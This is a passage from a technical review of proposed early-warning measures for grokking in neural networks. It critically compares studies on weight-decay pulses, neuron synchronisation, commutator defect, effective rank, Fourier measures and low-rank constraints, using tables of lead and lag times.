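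In the run presented in most detail, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. The shifts in generalisation time became ordered by the size and direction of the pulse between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, and stayed so.

Lin and Wang checked the pattern against chance. For each starting point, they fitted one straight line to the five increases and another to the five decreases. Five values in random order give an average R² of 1/4, so they rescaled R² to make chance equal 0 and a perfect line equal 1. Averaged over 30 runs, the rescaled value approached 1 towards the end of the plateau. The weight norm changed by about 4% at most, and these changes had almost no correlation with the changes in R² (median −0.03), so shrinking weights don't explain why the response became ordered.

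Early pulses also changed which solution the network reached. Lin and Wang took each copy and the original run at 95% test accuracy and measured the test loss along the straight line between their weights. After early pulses, the loss rose steeply in between, so the copy had reached a separate solution. After late pulses, the loss hardly rose, although the pulses still changed the timing. The solution seems to have been settled by then, and weight decay mainly affected how soon the network reached it.

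Their comparison with older measures used only four of the parity-matching runs. The correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so restricted loss here uses only the checkerboard part of the output. It led test loss by about 50 epochs, which is only two evaluations. Two measures in the style of Barak and colleagues, the distance of the weights from their initial values and the strength of the checkerboard in the last hidden layer, gave no early warning.

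The leads of 50 and 4,000 epochs are not exactly comparable, because the first is measured to the start of the fall in test loss and the second to 90% test accuracy, which comes later. The evidence also comes from only four selected runs. Still, the older measures stayed flat for most of the plateau, while the response to pulses changed markedly.

The long lead depends partly on which runs Lin and Wang chose. They trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy and 105 met all their criteria, including a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training data and reaching 60% test accuracy. They analysed the first 30 of these 105. They screened the sparse-parity runs similarly but not the 16 modular-addition runs, where the response also became ordered by dose before test accuracy rose. When they replaced weight decay with an ℓ₁ penalty,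 this ordering appeared only close to generalisation.

The response to pulses can't serve as a warning, because nobody can compute it until the copies have generalised. A network that never groks has no generalisation time to shift, so the method has no false-alarm rate. The method is better suited to locating a change in training afterwards.

### Neurons that agree on a pattern

Sivasankar's measure can be computed during training. It records the average activity of each hidden neuron over all inputs with the same answer, and splits this profile into the basic patterns of the task's group. For addition these are the Fourier waves. For other groups they are the irreducible representations, which play the same part. Each neuron then votes for its strongest pattern. If a share s of the neurons votes for the most popular of R patterns, the score is

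(s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R),

which is 0 if the votes are evenly split and 1 if they are unanimous. A network "synchronises" when its score reaches 0.50. A stricter rule requires the score to stay there for 500 steps.

One of the tasks is the permutation group S₅, whose 120 elements are the ways of reordering five objects. The measure uses five patterns for this group, so a score of 0.50 means that 60% of the neurons agree. All 20 networks synchronised before they grokked, even under the stricter rule. But ten of them did so before step 900, when the networks finished memorising their training data and the plateau began.

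The synchronisation was not left over from the random initial weights. Only two networks started above the threshold, and both fell well below it by the first checkpoint before synchronising at steps 300 and 400.

The time of synchronisation was a weak predictor of when a network would grok. On S₅ the rank correlation between the synchronisation step and the grokking step was 0.53, which is not significant after correcting for the nine tasks Sivasankar tested. Over all nine tasks it was 0.18. On S₅ the wait between synchronisation and grokking had a standard deviation of 1,518 steps, compared with 1,142 for the grokking step itself. Adding the average wait to the synchronisation step would therefore predict grokking less accurately than simply using the average grokking step.

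Whether the measure leads or lags can also depend on how a researcher orders the same data. Listing the nonzero numbers as successive powers of a suitable number makes multiplication modulo a prime behave like addition. Sivasankar computed the score from the same neurons twice, once with the answers in this order and once in ordinary counting order. The table gives results for the stricter rule, with 20 networks per prime. The averages exclude the networks that never synchronised.

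| Prime | Order of the answers | Synchronised before grokking | Average timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Powers | 19 of 20 | 1,960 steps before |
| 59 | Counting | 1 of 18 | 2,311 steps after |
| 97 | Powers | 17 of 19 | 1,237 steps before |
| 97 | Counting | 1 of 11 | 1,327 steps after |
| 113 | Powers | 13 of 20 | 405 steps before |
| 113 | Counting | 0 of 18 | 2,306 steps after |

The fixed threshold favours the order of powers, because untrained networks already score higher in that order than in counting order. At p = 97, the 95th percentile of their scores is 0.24 in the order of powers and 0.05 in counting order. When Sivasankar required an equal rise above these levels, the signal still appeared earlier in the order of powers in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime. A late signal can therefore mean that the researcher looked for the wrong patterns in a network that had already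 organised itself.

The current paper replaces a first version that made much stronger claims. That version called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking, but its experiment changed weight decay after synchronisation and did not manipulate synchronisation itself. It also called the measure the earliest available predictor, although memorisation comes earlier and synchronisation predicts the grokking step poorly. Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims, along with the permutation test that supported them. The test shuffled the labels to estimate the measure's chance level, but the shuffled scores varied by no more than rounding error (standard deviation at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶). Other papers still cite the lead over grokking that the first version reported on modular addition. The revised paper omits that analysis, and Sivasankar no longer relies on it.

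### The order of two training steps

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposed a measure that requires no knowledge of the task. Starting from the current weights, take a gradient step on one batch of examples, A, and then a step on another batch, B. Go back to the start and take the two steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is

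D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start, and η is the step size. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. Xu therefore treats D as a measure of how curved the loss is.

D also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose a network has one weight, both batches have a quadratic loss with curvature 1, and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. The end points differ by 0.7η², and D is 0.7/0.1 = 7. If the gradients shrink to 0.05 and −0.02 and the curvature stays at 1, D rises to 70. Gradients shrink as a network fits its training data, which can raise D unless the curvature shrinks too.

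Xu dates the onset of the defect to the first step when D exceeds 20 and is more than ten times its early baseline. For four operations modulo 97, all three runs grokked, and in each of these 12 runs the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. Xu reports a sign test with p = 2⁻¹². The test assumes that, without a real connection, onset would be as likely to follow grokking as to precede it, but memorisation would also pass because it comes before grokking too.

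Models trained on two other operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, yet D still rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline. In the grokking runs, it eventually reached at least 500 times its baseline. The curves overlapped early on, when a warning would have been useful, so the difference was clear only in hindsight. Xu concludes that the onset is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

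A follow-up by the same author, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied the same rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how many brackets are open at each point in a string. The onset came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 SCAN runs, and 200 to 65,000 steps before it in 15 Dyck runs. One other SCAN run grokked without a detectable onset, so an onset, as this rule defines it, isn't strictly necessary for grokking.

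These leads depend heavily on the definition of grokking. The main results require 98% test accuracy on three evaluations in a row, but a later analysis in the same paper uses the first step at 95%. For the same seeds and learning rates, the leads are much shorter under the second definition:

| Task | Seed | Onset (step) | Lead over 98%, three times in a row | Lead over first 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
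| Dyck | 42 | 200 | 2,700 | 400 |
| Dyck | 137 | 200 | 4,200 | 1,200 |
| Dyck | 2024 | 200 | 7,300 | 800 |
| SCAN | 42 | 700 | 5,800 | 2,300 |
| SCAN | 137 | 1,700 | 5,300 | 2,300 |
| SCAN | 2024 | 1,000 | 6,200 | 1,500 |

An even larger difference occurred in a Dyck run with a high learning rate, where accuracy kept jumping above and below 98%. Accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the onset, but did not stay above 98% for three evaluations until step 11,900. The paper counts this as a lead of 11,000 steps.

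The onset step is also a poor predictor of when a run will meet the 98% criterion. The three Dyck runs in the table all had their onset at step 200, but they met the criterion at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

Xu nonetheless finds that the lead is proportional to the grokking step raised to a power slightly above 1. The exponent is 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. This would follow even if the onset had nothing to do with grokking, because the lead is the grokking step minus the onset. When the onset is early, the lead is bound to correlate with the grokking step. For example, if the onset always came at step 1,000, a network that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that grokked at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. The exponent relating these two cases is 1.17.

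The follow-up also reports that none of its six control runs without weight decay grokked. It describes this as no false positives, but a false positive would usually be a control run that triggered the alarm, and the paper does not report how many did.

### Effective rank after grokking

The measures so far are meant to change before grokking. The effective rank of the embedding, which Truong (2026) examined in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, keeps changing long afterwards. Truong trained two-layer fully connected networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the weight norm at a different level in each group of runs. The rank counts as settled once it has completed 90% of its fall from its level at grokking to its final level. It settled a median of 18,000 steps after grokking on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to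 grok.

Measuring the effective rank at the grokking step therefore usually overestimates its final value, by a factor of three to five in these networks. Networks with similar ranks at that step can also end with very different ones. At one weight norm the rank was 46 at the grokking step and ended at 42, while at a slightly higher norm it was 48 and ended at 12. The networks at the lower norm never quite reached perfect test accuracy.

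The sign of this lag is not a finding, because Truong looks for the settling point only after the grokking step. Its length depends on the tolerance too. When Truong varied how close to the final level the rank had to come, the lag ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the grokking step. A more informative figure is the share of the total fall in rank that is already complete when the network groks. Truong compared three architectures under ordinary weight decay:

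| Network | Share of the fall complete at the grokking step |
|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 87% |
| Fully connected network | 66% |
| Transformer with layer normalisation | 25% |

The main change in effective rank comes before grokking in the first two networks and after it in the third. This also fits the earlier result on spectral entropy, which dropped sharply before grokking and continued to fall slowly afterwards. Whether a study reports that compression comes before or after grokking depends on whether it dates the start or the end of the compression.

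Layer normalisation probably caused the later compression, since the two transformers differed in nothing else, although Truong used few seeds for this comparison. Layer normalisation might delay compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To test this, Truong set criteria in advance and trained a transformer that rescales only its embeddings. That network had completed 90% of its compression by the grokking step, so insensitivity to scale does not explain the delay.

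A longer experiment on transformers without layer normalisation found a smaller error. The rank at the grokking step was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value, and the median lag was about 27,000 steps. However, a rank that seems final can still fall. In some fully connected networks with low weight decay, it stayed near 22 after grokking and collapsed to about 4 much later.

### Leads and lags compared

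The leads in the table below are not directly comparable, because the studies use different networks, thresholds and definitions of grokking. The last column shows whether a researcher could compute the measure during training. The table includes memorisation as a baseline that any useful warning has to beat.

| Measure | Task | Runs | Lead or lag | Needs the finished network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
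| Memorisation of the training set | Nine group and multiplication tasks | 179 | Leads in every run | No |
| Excluded loss | Addition modulo 113 | 1 (main run) | Rises for about 8,000 epochs before the jump | Yes, in its original form |
| Restricted loss | Parity matching | 4 | Leads test loss by about 50 epochs | No, but needs the correct rule |
| Distance from initial weights | Parity matching | 4 | Levels off early, with no later signal | No |
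| Ordered response to weight-decay pulses | Parity matching | 30 | Leads 90% accuracy by about 4,000 epochs | Yes, and the finished copies |
| Synchronisation | Permutation group S₅ | 20 | Leads in all 20, but before memorisation in 10 | No, but needs the task's group |
| Synchronisation, answers in order of powers | Multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113 | 60 | Average leads of 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps | No, but needs the task's group |
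| Commutator defect | Four operations modulo 97 | 12 | Leads by 600 to 1,600 steps | No |
| Commutator defect | SCAN | 12 | Leads by 800 to 112,000 steps in 11, with no onset in 1 | No |
| Commutator defect | Dyck | 15 | Leads by 200 to 65,000 steps | No |
| Error of a linear fit to log-probabilities | Modular addition | 17, of which 5 grokked | Median lead of 1,068 steps in 4, with 6 false alarms | No |
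| Synergy | Addition modulo 97, low weight decay | 5 | Rises twice before test accuracy, with no step counts | No, except to rescale the curve |
| First sharp drop in spectral entropy | Addition modulo 97 | 10 | Leads by 1,020 steps on average | No |
| Second descent of local complexity | MNIST | 1 (main run) | Starts at about the same time as delayed robustness | No |
| Settling of effective rank | Addition and multiplication modulo 59, fully connected network | 6 per weight norm, 16 settings | Median lags of 18,000 and 17,000 steps | Yes, for the final value |

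## Whether a measure works on other tasks and networks

Most of the evidence for early warning comes from modular arithmetic and other small algebraic tasks. Restricted loss is informative there because it isolates a known calculation, but researchers can't use it on tasks where they don't know the calculation. They have adapted the Fourier approach to other operations, non-commutative groups and images. For ordinary data, they have had to use measures that don't depend on knowing the solution.

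### Fourier measures for other operations

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures that don't require the key frequencies of the finished network. Both start from the Fourier transform of a weight matrix, such as the embedding. Let μₖ be the vector of cosine coefficients at frequency k, νₖ the vector of sine coefficients, and ‖·‖ the length of a vector.

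Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of waves that are more than half as large as the largest, comparing cosines with cosines and sines with sines. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures how evenly each frequency is split between its cosine and its sine:

FCR = (1/K) Σₖ min(‖μₖ‖/‖νₖ‖, ‖νₖ‖/‖μₖ‖),

where K is the number of frequencies. It is 1 if cosine and sine are equally strong at every frequency, and near 0 if one is much stronger.

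Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with three seeds for each operation. On addition, FFD fell and FCR stayed high, as expected from a Fourier circuit. A circuit with five equally strong key frequencies uses 10 of the 96 possible waves, so its FFD is about 0.10. Its FCR is high because placing numbers on a circle takes a cosine and a sine in equal amounts. On multiplication, FFD stayed at 1 and FCR fell.

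They do not derive the result for multiplication, but it follows from the order of the numbers. Multiplication behaves like addition when the numbers are listed as successive powers of one number, so a network can use waves over that order. In counting order, a circle made of such waves contains all 48 frequencies equally, which keeps FFD at 1. The effect on FCR can be seen with p = 7, where the order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and each number is half a turn from its negative (1 from 6, 3 from 4, and 2 from 5). A wave that makes an even number of turns therefore has the same value at x and −x and contains only cosines of x, while one that makes an odd number of turns contains only sines. With four even waves and one odd wave of equal strength, FCR is √(1/4), or 0.5. With two of each it is 1, so a network could learn multiplication without any drop in FCR.

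FFD computed in the order of powers would avoid this problem and treat multiplication like addition. Sivasankar's synchronisation score likewise gave a much later signal on multiplication in counting order.

The reordering also explains why inner layers trained on addition can be reused for multiplication, a result that surprised Furuta and colleagues. They froze the inner layers of a network that had grokked addition and trained only new embeddings and output weights on multiplication. The new network grokked, and with little training data it did so sooner than a network trained from scratch. Frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two operations, as expected if the operations differ mainly in where each number sits on the circle.

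Neither measure gives much warning. The turning point of FFD or FCR nearly coincided with the point at which accuracy levelled off.

### Polynomials

The pattern becomes harder to read when the operation is a polynomial. The table describes the embedding.

| Operation modulo 97 | FFD | FCR |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and a − b | Falls | Stays high |
| ab | Stays at 1 | Falls |
| ab + b | Falls | Falls |
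| aⁿ + bⁿ | Falls more for odd n | Falls more for even n |
| (a + b)ⁿ | Falls | Drops for even n |
| a² + ab + b² | Does not change | – |

Some of these results have a simple explanation. A network that computes a² + b² can give a and −a the same embedding because their squares are equal, and the embedding then has no sine part. But a researcher has to know the operation to know which measure should fall. The results also depend on which matrix is examined. For (a + b)ⁿ, the embedding looks like the one for addition, while the matrix from neurons to logits looks more like the one for multiplication.

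The last row is a useful negative case because the network, trained on 30% of the pairs, never generalised and FFD never changed. Furuta and colleagues attribute the failure to the polynomial not being factorisable, by which they mean that it can't be built from powers of a + b or a − b. But modulo 97 it equals (a + 36b)(a + 62b), so a lack of factors does not explain the failure. The network did grok when trained on 80% of the pairs.

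### Matrices in place of waves

Angles cannot represent an operation in which order matters, because adding two angles gives the same result either way round. Permutations of five objects, the group S₅, are such a case: swapping the first two objects and then the last four is different from doing it in reverse. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the angles with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the result of combining a and b. Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

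1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c a score equal to the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2 cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), so Fourier multiplication is a special case.

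In the four-dimensional "standard" representation of S₅, the trace equals the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, minus 1. It is 4 for the right answer, 2 for a candidate with two objects swapped, and −1 for one with every object in the wrong place. The simpler "sign" representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

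Chughtai and colleagues compute restricted loss by keeping only the representations that the finished network uses, and excluded loss by deleting them. Their main network on S₅ used the sign and standard representations. Deleting both from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.6, which is worse than the 4.8 from uniform guessing. Keeping only those two lowered the test loss by 70%. Training went through the same three phases as on modular addition, and restricted loss began to fall before the network grokked.

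A measure can mislead even when it tracks a correct component. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. Knowing the sign only narrows 120 candidates to 60, so a measure that tracked only the sign representation would have given a very early signal.

Chughtai and colleagues also analysed seven groups, with four seeds for each of two architectures. Deleting the key representations always badly damaged the finished networks, but keeping only those representations didn't always preserve performance. In transformers trained on addition modulo 118, the average restricted loss was 0.26, compared with a test loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The key representations also varied between seeds, so a researcher has to read them from the finished network, as with key frequencies. Sivasankar's score on S₅ avoids this step by taking a vote across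 neurons over all the patterns it considers.

Researchers disagree about whether networks multiply matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) cites later work that found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations. This dispute matters less for restricted and excluded loss when researchers compute them from the logits, because they then depend on the form of the output and not on how the neurons produce it.

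### Networks that use every frequency

McCracken and colleagues propose a single account of several mechanisms that earlier studies of modular addition had treated as different. Their account resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset.

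A prime modulus has no such smaller divisors. Instead, a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency rules out some candidate answers, and several together single out the correct one. McCracken and colleagues found this structure in fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli. This supports looking for waves in other network designs, at least on addition.

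They also prove how many frequencies are enough. For m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer scores m. It beats every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough with probability one half, and six with probability 0.9. Even for n = 1,130, six are enough with probability one half. This fits the small number of key frequencies in the networks of Nanda and colleagues.

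But a fully connected network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all n/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Restricted loss is informative only if a network has few key frequencies, and there is no reason to expect a count of frequencies like FFD to fall if the network uses all of them.

A measure of individual neurons can still work. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind on addition modulo 113 and computed each neuron's inverse participation ratio. This ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of the neuron's Fourier weights divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if the neuron uses a single wave and 1/m if it uses m waves equally. The average ratio rose throughout the plateau, so the neurons were specialising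 even though accuracy did not improve.

### Addition with pictures of letters

Fourier analysis also works when the numbers are represented by images. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given images of two letters, the model was trained to generate an image of the letter for their sum modulo 23. A separate image classifier identified the letter in the output.

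With one picture per letter and 90% of the pairs for training, the model memorised those pairs and much later generalised almost perfectly. Its attention layer used four of the 11 possible frequencies. In the next layer, Kim and colleagues looked for the products in the identity for cos(w₁(a + b)) and found

138,910 cos(w₁a) cos(w₁b) − 139,849 sin(w₁a) sin(w₁b).

The two coefficients are nearly equal and have opposite signs, as the identity requires. Across all four frequencies, the expected products explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the signals examined.

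With 256 pictures per letter, the original design failed to grok, even when made wider. It grokked, reaching 94% accuracy on unseen pairs, once Kim and colleagues added a layer before the attention layer. The new layer sorted the varied pictures into clearer groups by letter. They also track the entropy of the frequencies, but over the steps of drawing a single image rather than over training. This entropy marks the point after which the model can no longer correct a wrong letter, so it doesn't indicate when the model will grok.

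The inputs and outputs were new in this study, but the rule was still modular addition.

### A plateau without visible progress

Manning-Coe and colleagues compared modular addition with a physics task based on the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a grid of spins that each point up or down. They trained a convolutional network on 300 snapshots of a 16 × 16 grid to classify each as being in an ordered or a disordered phase. The trained network relied on a snapshot's energy, which depends on how many pairs of neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

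They therefore tracked how strongly the neurons' activity correlated with energy. Unlike the Fourier measure on addition, this correlation stayed roughly constant during the plateau and rose only when the network generalised. Two similar measures based on magnetisation, the sum of the spins, behaved the same way. During the plateau the weights moved almost directly towards zero, which suggests that weight decay caused most of the change in them. Knowing the right feature was not enough to get an early warning, although a feature that nobody measured could still have been forming.

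Other properties do change on this kind of data. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports that a network's layers became sparser as it grokked and changed only slightly afterwards. With standard initial weights and no weight decay, sparsity stayed constant and the network did not grok. Because these settings influence both sparsity and grokking, it is hard to tell whether one helps cause the other.

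### Three measures for ordinary data

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, proposed three measures that require no knowledge of the solution.

Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations below a threshold τ, averaged over the training examples. A high value means few neurons are active on a typical input. The paper does not give the value of τ.

Absolute weight entropy is computed from a layer's weights alone:

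H = −Σ |w| log |w|.

Despite its name, it is not an entropy in the usual sense, because the absolute weights do not add up to 1. It therefore depends on their size as well as their spread. Four equal weights are always spread evenly, yet H changes a great deal with their size:

| Size of each weight | H (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.37 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −5.55 |

H can fall because small weights shrink or because large ones grow. In a 200 × 200 layer whose weights are spread evenly between −0.57 and 0.57, halving every weight lowers H from about 12,100 to 10,000. Dividing the weights by their sum first would remove this effect.

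Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the output changes when a random 10% of a layer's weights become zero. If P(y) is the probability of class y before the change and P′(y) the probability after it, the measure is

Σ P(y) log [P(y)/P′(y)],

summed over all classes and examples. A low value means that the network's predictions survive the damage.

Approximate local circuit complexity is easy to confuse with local complexity, the density of linear-region boundaries near a data point. Local complexity is computed by moving the input while keeping the weights fixed, without using the output. Multiplying the final layer by ten doesn't move any boundaries, so local complexity stays the same, but the probabilities and approximate local circuit complexity change. Conversely, a network without nonlinear neurons has no boundaries, yet setting its weights to zero still changes its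 predictions.

Golechha tested the measures on a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights eight times their normal size. Activation sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose. Absolute weight entropy stayed constant while the network overfitted and dropped sharply as it generalised, and approximate local circuit complexity also fell. In a second run, which added a small reward for large weights, the weight norm rose during training, but the network still grokked and weight entropy still fell. This is good evidence against a falling norm as the cause of grokking, but weaker evidence for weight entropy as a progress measure, because weight entropy can fall when weights grow.

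Golechha tested only one other data set, the IMDb film reviews, using a recurrent network, and shows the results in a single plot. Golechha concludes that the measures can help to predict generalisation, but reports no lead times or false alarms for either data set. The MNIST set-up is also unclear, because the text describes a cross-entropy loss but the list of settings gives squared error. If the network learned to output 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, applying softmax to those outputs would give the right digit a probability of only 23%. Approximate local circuit complexity would then compare two nearly flat distributions.

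In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the measurements on a similar MNIST network without weight decay. Activation sparsity and approximate local circuit complexity again changed during grokking. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be a one-off, but the measures were not tested on a new kind of data.

### Requirements and cost

The measures differ in what a researcher must know and compute at each checkpoint. "Inputs" means examples without their labels.

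| Measure | Knowledge of the task | Data | Settings to choose | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The operation and its waves or representations | All pairs, seen and unseen, with labels | Key components | One pass over all pairs |
| FFD and FCR | Modular arithmetic | None | Matrix; threshold for FFD | One Fourier transform |
| Local complexity | None | Inputs | Radius and number of directions | 50 corners per data point for 25 directions |
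| O-information | None | Inputs | Number of groups and entropy estimator | Search through subsets |
| Effective rank | None | None | Matrix | One set of singular values |
| Description length | None | Training data with labels | Allowed rise in loss | Repeated compression and testing |
| Learning coefficient | None | Training data with labels | Sampling settings | Thousands of passes or more |
| Activation sparsity | None | Inputs | Layer and threshold | One pass |
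| Absolute weight entropy | None | None | Layer | One sum over weights |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | None | Inputs | Layer and share of weights removed | Two passes |

Restricted loss is the only measure that requires labels for examples outside the training set. These labels are available for a complete addition table, but on ordinary data a researcher who has them can simply measure test loss.

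The activation function matters most for local complexity, which has an exact meaning only in piecewise-linear networks. Activation sparsity also suits ReLU best, because an inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero. With an activation such as tanh, a neuron's output can be strongly negative, and the formula would count that neuron as inactive. O-information is less reliable with ReLU, because many exact zeros make its entropy estimates worse.

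The measures' computation grows at very different rates as tasks and networks get larger. For a group of n elements, restricted loss requires n scores for each of n² pairs, which is about 1.4 million scores for n = 113 but 373 million for permutations of six objects, where n = 720. An exhaustive search for O-information grows faster, because each extra group of neurons roughly doubles the number of subsets. Going from the ten groups used by Clauw and colleagues to twenty would make the search take about a thousand times longer. The computation for effective rank grows more slowly, increasing about eightfold when both sides of a matrix double.

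A general measure can still work in a much deeper network. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), Zhang and colleagues compared their 48-layer transformer with a two-layer one. In both, the complexity of the weights collapsed as test accuracy jumped, so the collapse gave no advance warning at either depth. Changing the number of bins or the block size altered the measured complexity but not when it collapsed.

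*Two Speeds of Learning* argues that three general measures, local complexity, O-information and weight sparsity, can detect grokking, but that none comes with a theory of why generalisation is delayed. Without such a theory, a measure's success on one network gives little reason to expect the same signal on another.

### Language models

The evidence from language-model training is limited. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that studies have not shown that the quantitative conclusions from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. Pretraining differs from grokking experiments in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data. A model that sees most of its text only once or a few times may never reach the near-perfect training accuracy that defines a plateau.

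The closest use of a grokking measure is the work on Pythia models, where local complexity fell during training. This fall accompanied a rise in robustness, not delayed generalisation. Barez and colleagues describe a version of the learning coefficient restricted to single attention heads. In a two-layer transformer, its curves separated heads with different functions, without anyone specifying those functions in advance. It takes a lot of compute, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

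The evidence is better for the general idea that internal changes can precede new abilities. Barez and colleagues report that in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before accuracy on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. But they found these patterns by looking for a particular mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues did when they looked for waves, so the result doesn't show that a general measure would also have changed before accuracy improved.

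Prakash and Martin applied a general measure to much larger models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For each layer, they estimated an exponent, α, that describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW become rarer as their size increases, where W is the weight matrix. Computing α requires no data and is done with software that Martin developed. Their theory treats 2 as the ideal value and lower values as a sign of overfitting, and both models had an unusually large number of layers below 2. The models were already fully trained. Prakash and Martin suggest that such layers may harm performance, but they did not test this.

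## Whether a measure tracks generalisation or only accompanies it

A measure can change early, and on many tasks, without playing any part in why a network generalises. One test is to intervene on the measured quantity during training. The other is to look for networks in which the measure changes as usual without generalisation, or in which generalisation appears or disappears without that change. Such a counterexample can't be due to the side effects of an intervention, but it can only count against a measure.

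### Effective rank with and without grokking

Mehendale and Chopra (2026) applied both methods to effective rank in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for 25,000 steps with weight decay 1, and 29 grokked. The other memorised its training pairs without generalising, as did six transformers trained with weaker weight decay.

The measurements cover the weights that feed the layer of neurons, starting at step 4,000. By then, weight decay of 1 has shrunk the random initial weights to 2% of their original size, which lowers effective rank whether or not the network groks.

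| Networks | Final test accuracy | Fall in effective rank after step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 that grokked, weight decay 1 | At least 95% | 60% on average |
| 1 that did not, weight decay 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 that did not, weight decay 0.3 | 9–13% | 17–19% |
| 3 that did not, weight decay 0.1 | 2–4% | 22–23% |

Weaker weight decay could explain part of this contrast, so the fairest comparison is among the 30 networks with weight decay 1 at the same step. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions accounted for 99% of the matrix's sum of squared singular values. At step 12,500, the count averaged 32 in the networks that had already grokked and 72 in those that grokked later, and it was 86 in the one that never grokked. Low rank therefore coincides with generalisation and is not just a result of longer training.

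The timing makes the fall in effective rank an unlikely trigger for grokking. All 29 networks memorised their training pairs within 250 steps, but they grokked anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before the grokking step, when test accuracy had already reached 34% on average. It fell fastest about 900 steps after the grokking step, however late that was.

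### Imposing low rank from the start

If networks couldn't generalise until their weights reached low rank, imposing low rank from the start of training should make them grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra replaced one weight matrix W with a product AB and trained A and B instead. A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can't exceed r. Most of the limits they chose were high enough for the solution, since the trained transformers needed only about 13 directions of the neurons' input weights and 8 of the embedding.

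Training A and B separately also affects how W changes during training, even if r is too large to restrict W. Each rank limit therefore needs a factorised full-rank control, with r = 128, in which W can be any matrix of its shape.

| Factorised matrix | r | Networks that grokked | Mean grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Neurons' input weights | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
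| Neurons' input weights | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Neurons' input weights | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Neurons' input weights | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Neurons' input weights | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 or 8 | 0 of 10 | – |

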